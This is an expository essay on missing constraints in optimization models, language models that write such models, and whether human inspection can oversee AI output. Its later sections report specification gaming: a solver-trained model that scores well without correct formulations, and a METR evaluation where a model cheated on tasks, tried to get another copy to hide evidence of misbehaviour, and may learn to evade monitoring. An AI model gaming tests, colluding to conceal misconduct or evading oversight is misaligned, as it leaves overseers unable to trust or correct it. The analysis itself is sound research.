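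Trutnevyte warns that the result may not hold outside Britain, which was opening its electricity market to competition in the 1990s. Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte (2025) later compared European countries in *Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions*. Countries that liberalized late and strongly supported renewable power had the lowest relative costs and emissions, which suggests that how a country runs its market affects the gap.

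### Covering more of the near-optimal set

HSJ produces a few plans and can miss others that matter. In the three-source example, the near-optimal set is a four-sided region. HSJ found three of its corners but missed the fourth, which has 75 units of solar and 25 of nuclear at a cost of 5,250. *What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2023) reports that in large models HSJ often misses plans with a very high or very low share of one technology.

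One remedy is to maximize and then minimize each technology in turn. Another is to solve the model many times with random weights on the technologies. Chang, Brill and Hopkins had already described a random method for planning wastewater treatment. Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, who developed a faster solver for MGA, say that random weights give a good sample if there is time for enough runs.

Pedersen and colleagues went further and mapped the whole near-optimal set. Their method draws a shape through the corners it has found and searches outward from each side. In the example, searching from the side between the all-solar plan and the wind-and-nuclear plan finds the missing corner. The map is complete when no side leads to a new point. Every mixture of near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so people can also choose plans from inside the shape, such as one with 40 units of wind and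 60 of solar, which costs 5,120.

They applied this to a model of 30 European countries with a 95% cut in carbon dioxide emissions and a 10% margin on cost. Mapping the set took 244 runs of the model, compared with 12 for the method that maximizes and minimizes each technology. At up to 15 minutes a run, that is up to 61 hours of computing instead of 3. They then drew 500,000 plans from the map and found some that were slightly more expensive than the optimum but used less land or shared the burden more equally among countries.

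The map can include only a few variables, because the calculation became impractical with more than ten. Pedersen and colleagues therefore used totals, such as all the wind power in Europe. The method also doesn't work for models with whole-number decisions, such as school timetabling, because combining half of one timetable with half of another doesn't produce a valid timetable.

They suggest that people are more likely to carry out plans in the crowded parts of the map, because many different systems have the same totals. That would be true if people chose systems at random. But having many ways to build a given amount of wind power does not make any of them acceptable to the people who live nearby.

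Those people usually care where the turbines go. Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger's method, SPORES, penalizes each technology separately at each site. The penalty rises with the share of the site's potential that earlier plans used. If a plan puts 80 units of wind on a ridge with room for 100, and 20 on a coast with room for 200, the ridge gets a penalty of 0.8 and the coast 0.1. The next plan can then move turbines from the ridge to the coast, whereas ordinary HSJ would favor giving up wind in the region.

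In tests on a European model with 97 locations, searching for plans that used different locations came at the expense of searching for plans that used different technologies, and vice versa. With a fixed number of plans, searching only for different technologies could miss systems that spread their equipment more evenly, which local people might prefer. The study recommends combining both kinds of search, then refining the results with people's feedback.

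Faster methods ease this trade-off. A solver passes through many near-optimal plans on the way to each optimum and normally discards them. *Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024) kept these plans and covered the near-optimal set of a small energy model five times faster than existing methods, though it may run out of memory on large models. *G-ORACLE* (2026) proposes another fast geometric method.

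### How large a margin to allow

The margin determines which plans people can see. The table gives the limits for the three-source example, with each column calculated separately.

| Margin | Least wind | Most solar | Most nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 5% | 0 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 8% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The residents' limit of 40 units of wind adds at least 2.4% to the cost. With a margin of 2%, every plan has at least 50 units of wind, and someone who sees only those plans might conclude that the region needs that much. With a margin of 8%, the cost limit doesn't rule out any mixture.

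The margin is useful only if it is at least as large as the amount by which the missing constraint would worsen the optimal value, which the planners do not know. The haulier would need a margin of 8.9%, so every plan within a 5% margin would still send at least 55 lorries through the village.

According to the 2025 review by Lombardi and colleagues, most energy studies use a margin between 2% and 20%. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), for example, uses 10%. The evidence for these figures is thin, consisting mainly of Trutnevyte's British test and some pilot studies with the people involved. In Swiss interviews that Trutnevyte cites, people said they would accept costs 30% higher for goals such as energy independence, but they may not be willing to pay that much in practice.

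Other fields may need much larger margins. Victor Smith's constraints on taste raised the cost of the cheapest diet by 56%, and Locks's raised it by 122%. A 20% margin would have excluded every diet that met either set of constraints, however many alternatives the solver produced. People might have accepted a less varied diet than these constraints required, but the cheapest diets were so monotonous that even this may have cost over 20% more.

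Lombardi and colleagues advise modellers to state their margin and try both tighter and wider ones. For studies with little time, they suggest testing any claim that a technology is essential by minimizing that technology within the budget. In the example, wind is essential at a 1% margin but not at 5%. The test has to cover combinations too. At 5%, the region can do without either wind or solar, but not both, because all nuclear would cost 5,400.

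### Comparing the plans

Reading Pedersen and colleagues' 500,000 plans at one minute each would take 347 days without a break. Brill, Chang and Hopkins had wanted only a small number of plans. In *MGA*, Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) later reported experiments supporting the idea that people working with a computer do better with a few different plans than with a set of similar ones.

Someone therefore has to reduce the list. Trutnevyte picked nine plans whose capacities differed as much as possible, and Sinha grouped many plans into clusters and showed one from each. Both relied on differences that the model measures, so two plans with the same total wind power may look like duplicates to an analyst even if only one puts turbines beside a particular village.

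People can also narrow the list themselves with sliders or decision trees. Someone who sees the alternatives and then moves a slider to "at most 40 units of wind" is adding a constraint. San Francisco's officials did much the same when they ticked boxes to compare school timetables. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines MGA with multi-criteria decision analysis, which ranks options on several criteria. Ranking makes a long list manageable, but it can reflect only the criteria that someone has listed.

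The result also depends on who sees the plans. If only the haulier's managers do, they can still choose the plan that saves 90 a day over the one with 10 village trips. Lombardi and colleagues recommend involving policymakers, companies and civil society in the search, but say that larger and more varied field trials are still needed.

Even if everyone takes part, one group's choice can limit another's. *Enabling agency* (2023) found that European regions had a lot of freedom in their energy investments, but that national strategies had significant effects across borders. In the three-source example, if one city insists on 62.5 units of nuclear power, it uses up the whole 5% margin and everyone else has to use wind. The people who choose first may spend the money that would have paid for someone else's preference.

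### Limits that no variable represents

MGA can vary only what the model contains. Suppose the villagers would accept 20 lorries a day, but none while children are walking to school. The haulier's model counts trips but has no times of day, so it treats 10 trips at noon and 10 trips at half past eight as the same plan. Generating more alternatives would not separate them. SPORES can move turbines between places because its developers had already thought of location and given each place its own variable.

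Start times were decision variables in Boston, so planners could have searched the near-optimal timetables for one that changed school start times less. An airline's overbooking model, by contrast, has a variable for the number of extra tickets but none for whether staff may remove a seated passenger. Generating alternative overbooking levels would therefore not have produced the rule David Dao needed, which was a ban on removing passengers who were already seated.

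A varied list of plans can still help people notice what the model leaves out. For example, a villager who sees the plan with 10 trips may ask what time the lorries will come, and the haulier can then add arrival times to the model and solve it again.

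## Language models that write optimization models

A villager may notice that the haulier's model leaves out the time of day, but someone still has to write the new constraint. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this work. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, the language model writes the variables, objective and constraints as code, and a solver finds the optimum.

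A constraint can go missing because the language model omits it, even though it is in the description, or because the user never mentioned it. Several groups have measured the first failure by checking the code against the description, but researchers have seldom tested the second.

### From a competition to trained systems

The work gained attention through a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. *NL4Opt Competition* (2023) explains that turning a real problem into a form a solver can use still took a lot of effort, and that the organizers wanted to automate part of it. The first task was to write a program that could pick out the parts of a problem described in words, and the second was to have it write the problem as a linear program. The entry described in *A Novel Approach for Auto-Formulation of Optimization Problems* (2023) came third in the second task, with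 an accuracy of 0.867.

OptiMUS, a well-known early system, divides the work among several language-model agents. According to *MiniOpt* (2026), OptiMUS uses an existing language model without further training. Other systems train the language model on optimization problems, often with feedback from a solver. In *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), the language model writes a formulation and code, a solver runs the code, and the result determines the reward. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. The method in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) gives its main reward only if the code runs and the solver's result matches the known answer.

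In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on vehicle routing, a problem that UPS and Amazon face. The model solved 0.6% of the 700 problems in their benchmark before training and 93% afterwards. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 95%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 65%. The best earlier system trained specifically for optimization, which also used solver feedback, solved 15%.

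Scores vary this much partly because language models do best on familiar problems. In *OPT-Engine* (2026), rewording a textbook problem or changing its objective barely affected accuracy, but adding even a simple constraint lowered it sharply. Real problems rarely match the textbook version, and people often won't accept a plan that ignores the extra constraints.

### Errors in stated constraints

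The largest error study is by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*. They gave 484 fully specified problems to 13 language models, and experts in operations research checked all 6,292 results. The experts' counts add up to 2,084 results (33%) with at least one error. The list of constraints was wrong in 571 (9%), the variables in 1,126 (18%) and the objective in 92 (1.5%). In 675 (11%), the code did not match the written formulation. These counts overlap because some results had more than one kind of error.

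A constraint error could be an omission or a misreading, such as "at most two" where the description required exactly two. The experts did not label these separately. They also counted it as a coding error if the code left out a constraint that the formulation contained. The study therefore does not give a rate for omissions alone.

| Language model | Optimal value correct | Formulation and code correct | Wrong, as a share of those with the correct value | Constraint errors |
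|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% | 33.7% |

SIRL, the system trained with solver feedback, found the correct optimal value more often than any of the other 12 systems but ranked seventh for correct formulations. One would expect this from training that rewards only the value, but SIRL's size may also explain it, since SIRL is much smaller than most of the systems that ranked above it. Across all 13 systems, 580 of the 4,788 results with the correct value (12%) had incorrect formulations.

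These rates probably overstate how often the best commercial systems err on easy problems. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because those models would have made too few mistakes to study on these 484 problems. They add that such systems can still fail on harder problems, which are also much more difficult for experts to check.

A smaller analysis in *SemOPT* (2026) also points to constraints. Its system searches for and corrects errors in its own formulations, but still got 40 problems wrong on three benchmarks. Of these errors, 28 were in the mathematical formulation, and constraints were the largest source of those. According to the paper, constraints are the hardest part to recover from a problem description because they carry requirements that the description only implies.

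### Why solver feedback misses an omission

When the code fails, the solver returns an error message that the language model can use to try again. *NLData2Opt* (2026) lists typical failures, such as a constraint that uses an undefined variable, data for a quantity that does not exist, or a missing semicolon. The solver also reports when constraints contradict one another.

Omitting a constraint causes no failure, because it only enlarges the feasible set. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) notes that existing systems typically start debugging only when the code produces an error, so they never look for the omission. Automatic repair could even introduce an omission. If a language model misreads one constraint and the solver reports "infeasible", deleting a different, correct constraint may also clear the message.

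As a second check, benchmarks compare the optimal value with a known answer. A firm with a new problem has no such answer, and the comparison misses any omitted constraint that does not bind. Suppose a benchmark includes the haulier's problem with two limits, at most 20 trips a day through the village and at most 90 by the bypass. The optimum is 20 and 80, at a cost of 980. A language model that omits the bypass limit gets the same answer and passes. If the village road later closes, the correct optimization model will have no feasible solution for 100 lorries, while the faulty one will have a solution that puts all 100 on the bypass.

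The comparison can also fail a correct formulation, for example if the code measures cost in pence instead of pounds. *SOVER* (2026) makes both points. An audit in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such mistakes can be fairly rare. Three experts checked 64 formulations written by an unaided language model. The comparison had passed 58 of them, but the experts found that three of those were structurally wrong. It had also failed one that the experts judged correct.

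Luo and colleagues test each kind of constraint separately to catch missing ones that don't affect the optimal plan. They remove the objective and use the solver to check whether the code allows a plan that breaks exactly one kind of constraint. In the haulier's case, the plan could be 5 village trips and 95 by the bypass. Code without the bypass limit accepts this plan, which correct code would reject. They also test a plan that meets every limit, such as 15 and 85. If the code rejects that, the language model has probably invented a constraint or made one too strict.

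Their system's score rose from 89% to 93% with these tests in its training. They did not check every constraint in the final answers, so some of the 93% may still be missing constraints. The tests also depend on experts to write out the correct constraints for each type of problem, so they can't reveal a constraint that the experts left out.

Another language model can audit the result by comparing it with the description. Li and colleagues built an auditor with separate parts for checking objectives, variables, constraints and code. It scored 0.58 for constraint errors, against 0.50 for a single language model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. It also reported at least one error in 15% of the 484 formulations that experts had certified as correct. An auditor like this could catch some dropped constraints, but if the haulier's description leaves out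 the villagers, a formulation that also leaves them out will match it.

### Benchmarks with nothing left out

A benchmark problem needs a known answer, so it usually states everything required to reach one, and researchers treat missing information as a defect. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts checked the common benchmarks and found errors in 54% of the problems in IndustryOR, which many studies use. A separate review for *OptiMind* (2025) found errors in 50%. Some problems had wrong answers, while others had missing data or ambiguous descriptions. Both teams produced cleaned versions, which are better for measuring whether a language model can translate a description accurately but less like the incomplete description a haulier would give.

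A language model could in principle supply some missing constraints from common sense. Its training text contains many warnings about salt, for instance, whereas Dantzig's diet program contained only what he put into it. *Opt-Verifier* uses textbook knowledge in a similar way. In one example, the language model at first left out the rule that whatever flows into a junction must flow out again, but added it when the researchers prompted it to write out the standard model for that type of problem. This works for constraints that belong to a standard problem, but the standard transport model has no limit on how many lorries villagers will accept.

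Comparing optimal values may also discourage language models from adding sensible constraints. Suppose a benchmark contained Dantzig's diet problem as he first wrote it, with the 200 bouillon cubes in the official answer. A language model that added a limit on salt would get a different optimal value, and the benchmark would mark it wrong. Training that rewards only the official value would teach the language model to leave the limit out.

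### Asking the user what is missing

A system can ask the user about missing information instead of guessing. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Before You Optimize*. They took 100 complete problems and looked at the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that could not be inferred from the rest of the description. They hid about half of these facts, 178 in all. For example, a delivery problem might omit whether the courier has to return to the depot. The language model could then question a simulated user, who knew the hidden facts but never volunteered them.

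Four off-the-shelf language models each asked two to four questions on average before saying they were ready. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered all the important facts in 58% of runs, and the others did so in 43–51%. The models also made unstated assumptions, such as that the courier returns to the depot.

Ge and colleagues then designed a method that keeps a list of unresolved gaps and bases its questions on them. With multiple-choice questions, it raised the success rate of one language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 51% to 68%. But it asked roughly ten questions instead of two or three, and some users might not have the patience to answer that many. With open questions, its success rate was only 54%, and it stopped too early in 41% of runs. An interview method adapted from an existing system, ORPilot, did slightly better with open questions, at 58%.

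All these facts came from the original problems, so the test covers only limits that the user knows but did not mention, not those that nobody has thought of. Ge and colleagues call a description complete if every plausible way of filling it in leads to the same formulation, which leaves open what counts as plausible. The missing cap on village trips makes the haulier's description incomplete only if someone considers the villagers. In the test, a question about the neighbours would earn no credit unless the original problem had mentioned them.

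Some systems ask only about numbers. *SAILOR* (2026) assumes that the description already fixes the structure of the problem, and asks for missing costs, capacities and limits. It could ask whether the cap on village trips should be 20 or 40, but only if the haulier had already said there was a cap.

### Reacting to a proposed plan

People may also state a limit only after they see a plan that breaks it. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to scheduling meetings. Users criticize suggested times in conversation, and the software uses their comments to find better ones.

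Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested a similar approach on San Francisco's school start times, which Martin had helped to plan. They used a simplified problem with ten schools and three possible times, which allows 59,049 timetables. Language models played the parts of principals, parents and officials in nearly 3,500 conversations. Each model had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, but had to describe its preferences as an ordinary person might. Conversation led to the highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% for a single exchange, even when the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at once.

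A specialized system with its own prompts and tools found better timetables in fewer exchanges than a general-purpose chatbot. Its advantage shrank with newer language models. One weakness of the chatbot was that it wrote new code instead of using tested tools, which led to modelling errors that the user could not see.

The gap between 65% and 17% is good evidence that a single description is a poor way to find out what someone wants. It is weaker evidence about real users, because the simulated users had complete preferences from the start. A parent might realize only days after the conversation that a 7:50 start clashes with a work shift. Users also might not know the answer to a question. In one sample conversation, the system asks a principal whether any schools share bus routes, and the principal doesn't know. Drossman and colleagues say that a large study with human decision-makers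 would be ideal but slow and expensive.

The scoring formulas cover only start times, so no simulated parent could object to anything else, such as a dangerous road crossing near the school. Each conversation aims to satisfy one person, and the best timetable for one principal may give another school the early start that its families dread. If the haulier is the only person in the conversation, the system can learn of the villagers' limit only if the haulier already knows it or if a question prompts the haulier to ask them.

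## Whether human inspection works for AI as it did for operations research

Operations researchers have rarely needed a complete list of constraints, because they could treat the solver's first answer as a draft. When someone noticed a problem with it, they added a constraint and solved the model again, as Dantzig did with his diet. If people can inspect AI systems' work the same way, they can leave much out of their instructions and correct the results afterwards. Whether this approach carries over depends on how well inspection worked in operations research and on whether AI systems produce answers that people can inspect.

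### The case for treating answers as drafts

John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, wanted models that managers could correct. He began his 1970 paper, *Models and Managers*, by complaining that managers "practically never use" the models that researchers build for them. He asked for models that managers could easily understand, steer and question, and that covered as much of what mattered as possible. He also wanted them to be "robust", meaning hard to get absurd answers from, and "adaptive", meaning that people could adjust them as they learned more. Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, recalled that models of the time often left out key parts of a problem because nobody could measure them credibly. He preferred to use a manager's estimate. Managers also tended to reject models they didn't understand. This frustrated the modellers, but a manager who won't act on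 an unexplained answer has some protection against a missing constraint.

Geoffrion (1976), in *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers*, added that people need to know why a plan is optimal, which a solver does not tell them. He proposed building a second model, simple enough to solve by hand. In one study he used a model with over 1,400 yes-or-no variables to decide how many warehouses a manufacturer should have and where to put them. His simple version spread the customers evenly over the map and balanced the fixed cost of each warehouse against the cost of deliveries from it. The best number of warehouses was then proportional to

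(ρt/f)^(2/3).

Here ρ is the density of demand, t is the freight rate and f is the fixed cost of a warehouse. If the freight rate rises by 13%, the number of warehouses should rise by about 8.5%, from 26 to 28.2. In the full model, the number rose from 26 to 28.

The simple model was much worse at predicting the number of warehouses. It gave about 41, while the full model gave 24. It ignored each warehouse's distance from the factory, and another simple model that included this distance gave 26. McCarl had warned that people can recognize an unrealistic answer only if they already have an idea of sensible values. A rough second model can give them that idea, but it would not have helped the haulier, because a simplified version of the haulier's model would also leave out the villagers.

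In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made a similar case for AI, arguing that developers could provide advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of as a single agent with goals of its own. People would review the results. For example, a service could design a bridge, and engineers would decide whether to build it. If this works, nobody has to write down everything that people value before using the service, just as nobody had to foresee the problem with bouillon cubes before solving the diet problem.

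### How well people correct algorithms

Even in operations research, many models went without proper inspection. Brown and Rosenthal, in *Optimization Tradecraft*, report an "astonishing number" of chances to fix models already in use. Some were too large to solve, others produced strange results, and their builders had not documented them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, give examples of pricing software that ran without supervision and made obvious errors. One program priced a textbook at $23 million. Another error priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000.

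Where people do check, they often correct the answer and leave the model as it was, which is called an override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a study at a car-parts retailer, explains that most firms allow overrides because managers might have information that the software lacks. But managers also have their own interests. According to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarizes data from a large retailer, managers improved on the software's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were very uncertain. They could make the forecasts worse when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

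In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm chooses which items workers should pack in which box, and in what order, to fill the boxes well. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* measured both the workers' overrides and an attempt to learn from them. It reports that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, but overall the departures increased packing time.

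The researchers then revised the algorithm to allow for the packers' behaviour and randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. In this field experiment (2021), the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing them took 4.5% less time on average. Inspection and repair worked on a large scale here, but the gain was modest. The result suggests that firms should record overrides even when most are mistakes, because the pattern can show where the model needs correcting.

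Little describes mixed evidence on whether models improve when people add their own estimates. Decisions improved in two field experiments and one laboratory study. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, people who used a model based on their own judgments made worse decisions on average.

Little also quotes an email from Marshall Fisher, who had built models for delivery routes and shop inventories. Fisher thought firms could either automate a model fully, which required a very accurate model and a period of validation, or put it under a manager's direction, where a simple and transparent model always did better than a complex one. Most of his failures had come from giving managers sophisticated models they could not understand. He added that once a simple model has been in use for a while, the manager may tire of looking after it, and the firm can sometimes automate the decision.

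People may inspect a model for only part of the time it is in use. Little noticed that once companies built models into their data systems, managers tended not to realize the models were there and called the results "data". People who mistake a model's output for a measurement are unlikely to ask which constraint is missing.

### When an objective leaves something out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a well-known reason to expect worse from AI. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and the result can be very bad if people care about one of them. The haulier's solver sets village traffic to an extreme when it sends every lorry through the village to save 0.01 a trip.

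Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this concern into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI agent an objective, called a proxy, that includes only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue (r), the quality of engagement (e), the diversity of content (d) and the community's well-being (w), but they reward only the first two. With a floor of zero added for simplicity, the agent's problem is

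maximize r + e subject to r² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100, and r, e, d, w ≥ 0.

The limit of 100 represents users' finite attention. Suppose that r and e start at 1, and d and w at 7.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
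| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designers gain at first, then lose everything they gained, while the proxy score keeps rising. At the end, the agent gives up the last two units of diversity and well-being to raise its score by 0.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this must do great harm. It assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that large changes in any direction lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. It also assumes that the agent keeps optimizing the same proxy indefinitely. If at least one omitted attribute can then fall far enough, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be.

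The last two assumptions can fail when a task is bounded. The haulier has 100 lorries to send, so the village gets at most 100 a day however thoroughly the solver optimizes. In the content example, the floor of zero limits the final loss to about 1.9. The theorem gives more reason to worry about systems that run for a long time and control a lot of resources than about a single timetable.

An almost correct objective can produce a very wrong result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the objective is right except that it also rewards an intermediate step towards the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 but takes 50 rounds each time, so pursuing it earns about 2 a round. If the objective mistakenly gives 5 a round for waiting at the intermediate step, the agent will earn more by waiting there forever. Someone reading the objective might think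 the error was minor, but would see from watching the agent that it never reached the goal.

### Changing the objective as the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied an agent that a person checks at regular intervals and can switch off or give a new objective. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because the agent might do enormous damage before the first one. In the worst case, the best choice is to switch it off immediately.

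The result is better if the agent doesn't waste resources, so that it reduces diversity only as much as it must to raise revenue or engagement. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the agent. The person can stop it at that point if revenue and engagement rise by 1 between checks. If they rise by 6, they will already be at 7 by the first check, and the whole gain will have disappeared.

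The theorem therefore partly supports inspection, as long as the agent does not change the world faster than people can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not make it harder for people to change its objective. Their proof also assumes that the person can see every attribute and knows how much each one matters. A haulier at head office who never visits the village does not meet this condition.

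They get a still better result by combining regular checks with an agent that leaves all the omitted attributes unchanged between checks. The process then reaches the best possible state, but they concede that such an agent would be hard to build, since its designers may not know which attributes they have omitted.

### How much there is to read

Inspection was easiest in operations research when the output was short, non-experts could see its faults, and people had time to object before the plan took effect. It also helped if they could reverse a bad decision and if their judgments did not change how the solver behaved.

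Stigler's diet was easy to inspect because it had only five foods. Boston's timetable covered 125 schools, but thousands of people inspected it at once, and each family had to check only one or two schools. Computer code does not have that many readers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are changes added to a program's code, normally after colleagues review them.

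By April 2026 the company had roughly met its target, and it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. A typical AI-authored change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes, but was still short enough for one person to read. The problem was that the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

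If these percentages cover the same periods as the volumes, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the reviewers were not neglecting their work. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and strongly encouraged their use, so other firms may see a smaller shift. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings from research on pull requests. One study found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that people often steered the AI agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Another analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. In contrast, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human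 review.

### Faults that a layman can see

Dantzig's wife needed no training to object to two pounds of bran. Many AI outputs are just as easy to judge, including menus, travel plans and school timetables. A non-programmer can't review code this way, and even an expert can miss a constraint that the code leaves out. The tests of machine-written optimization models showed that a program can give the correct optimal value from an incorrect formulation.

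Some faults in operations research were just as hard to see. UPS engineers had to follow ORION's early routes by car for months before they understood what was wrong, and the haulier's managers would see nothing odd in a plan that was cheap and physically possible. The important difference is between plans and instructions that produce plans. A parent can check a start time of 7:15 against a working day, but can't yet check the start times that a program will set next year.

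### Time to object and ways to undo the result

Boston published its timetable nine months before it was due to take effect, which gave parents time to protest. Uber's pricing software raised fares immediately, and staff needed 42 minutes to suspend the surge after the London Bridge attack. Some AI systems leave time for inspection and others don't. A chatbot's meal plan has no effect until someone follows it, but an agent that can send messages or make purchases does so while it is still working on the task.

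Code review normally creates a pause before a change takes effect. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company shortened that pause by sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. It kept up with the volume by bypassing human reviewers rather than helping them work faster. A pause that slows production is hard to preserve when managers have set a target for speed.

Software has the advantage that developers can usually restore an earlier version. The evidence here favours the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If less human review had let through many serious faults, both figures would probably have risen.

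This is reasonable evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence about missing constraints that nobody has noticed, because developers reverse a change only after someone finds a fault in it. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture incidents, undetected defects or how easy the code will be to maintain. Restoring old code also doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it ran, just as Uber could refund a fare but could not give a ride to someone who had already walked home.

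### Whether the solver responds to how people judge it

A linear programming solver returns the same optimum whether or not anyone checks it. In Vietnam, officers whose careers depended on the body count had reason to inflate it. AI systems can be more like the officers, because developers train them with rewards and the systems can find ways to score well without doing the task.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

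When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The problem resembles the one with the body count, because the judges had to decide what counted as success after seeing what the system had done.

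The result does not show that the model would deceive a person reviewing its ordinary work. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Agents have sometimes gone beyond the intended scope of their tasks, and a reviewer who checks only the final answer may miss this.

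METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported such behaviour, since this suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer of Dantzig's diet did not have this problem, because he could be sure that the new limit had removed the bouillon from the menu.

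### AI-assisted review

One reply is that AI can help with the reading. In He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The added reviews could be one reason reversals did not increase, but the study cannot separate their effect from other explanations, such as better AI-written code.

The benefit depends on what the human reviewers do. Suppose a careful person and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of faults and miss faults independently of each other. Together they miss 16%. If the person starts approving whatever the AI reviewer has passed, together they miss 40%, the same as the AI reviewer alone. A study by He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed flat. This is consistent with people relying on the automated review, though a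 heavier workload could also have caused it.

If both reviewers only compare the code with the instructions, the second adds little protection against a limit missing from those instructions. AI review is more useful when the reviewer has different information, such as complaints from residents or records of past overrides.

### Staged permissions

An organization can also let an AI system act alone only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, then extend its permissions as evidence accumulates. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. Fisher's path from a manager's tool to full automation is similar, as is the rule suggested earlier for Uber, under which a person would have to approve high fares.

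This approach reserves scarce human attention for the decisions that need it most, and it fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirement that the agent should not change the world too quickly between checks. But a good record under supervision may not predict how a system will behave with more freedom. Fisher could validate a routing model on past deliveries because the model did not react to the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and says that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

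Someone also has to sort actions into safe and unsafe ones, and that person can miss a constraint. A change to a delivery route is easy to reverse, so the haulier might let software make such changes without approval. The lorries may then pass the school for weeks before anyone complains.

### Narrower outputs

The remaining option is to ask the AI system for something smaller and easier to inspect, as Drexler's proposal implies. The haulier could ask a language model to write the optimization model and let an ordinary solver choose the routes. People would then only need to read a short list of constraints, and the solver would not adapt to their judgments. Brown and Rosenthal insist that every optimization model should come with a non-mathematical summary and a verbal description of the formulation. A villager could read these and ask why there is no constraint about the school.

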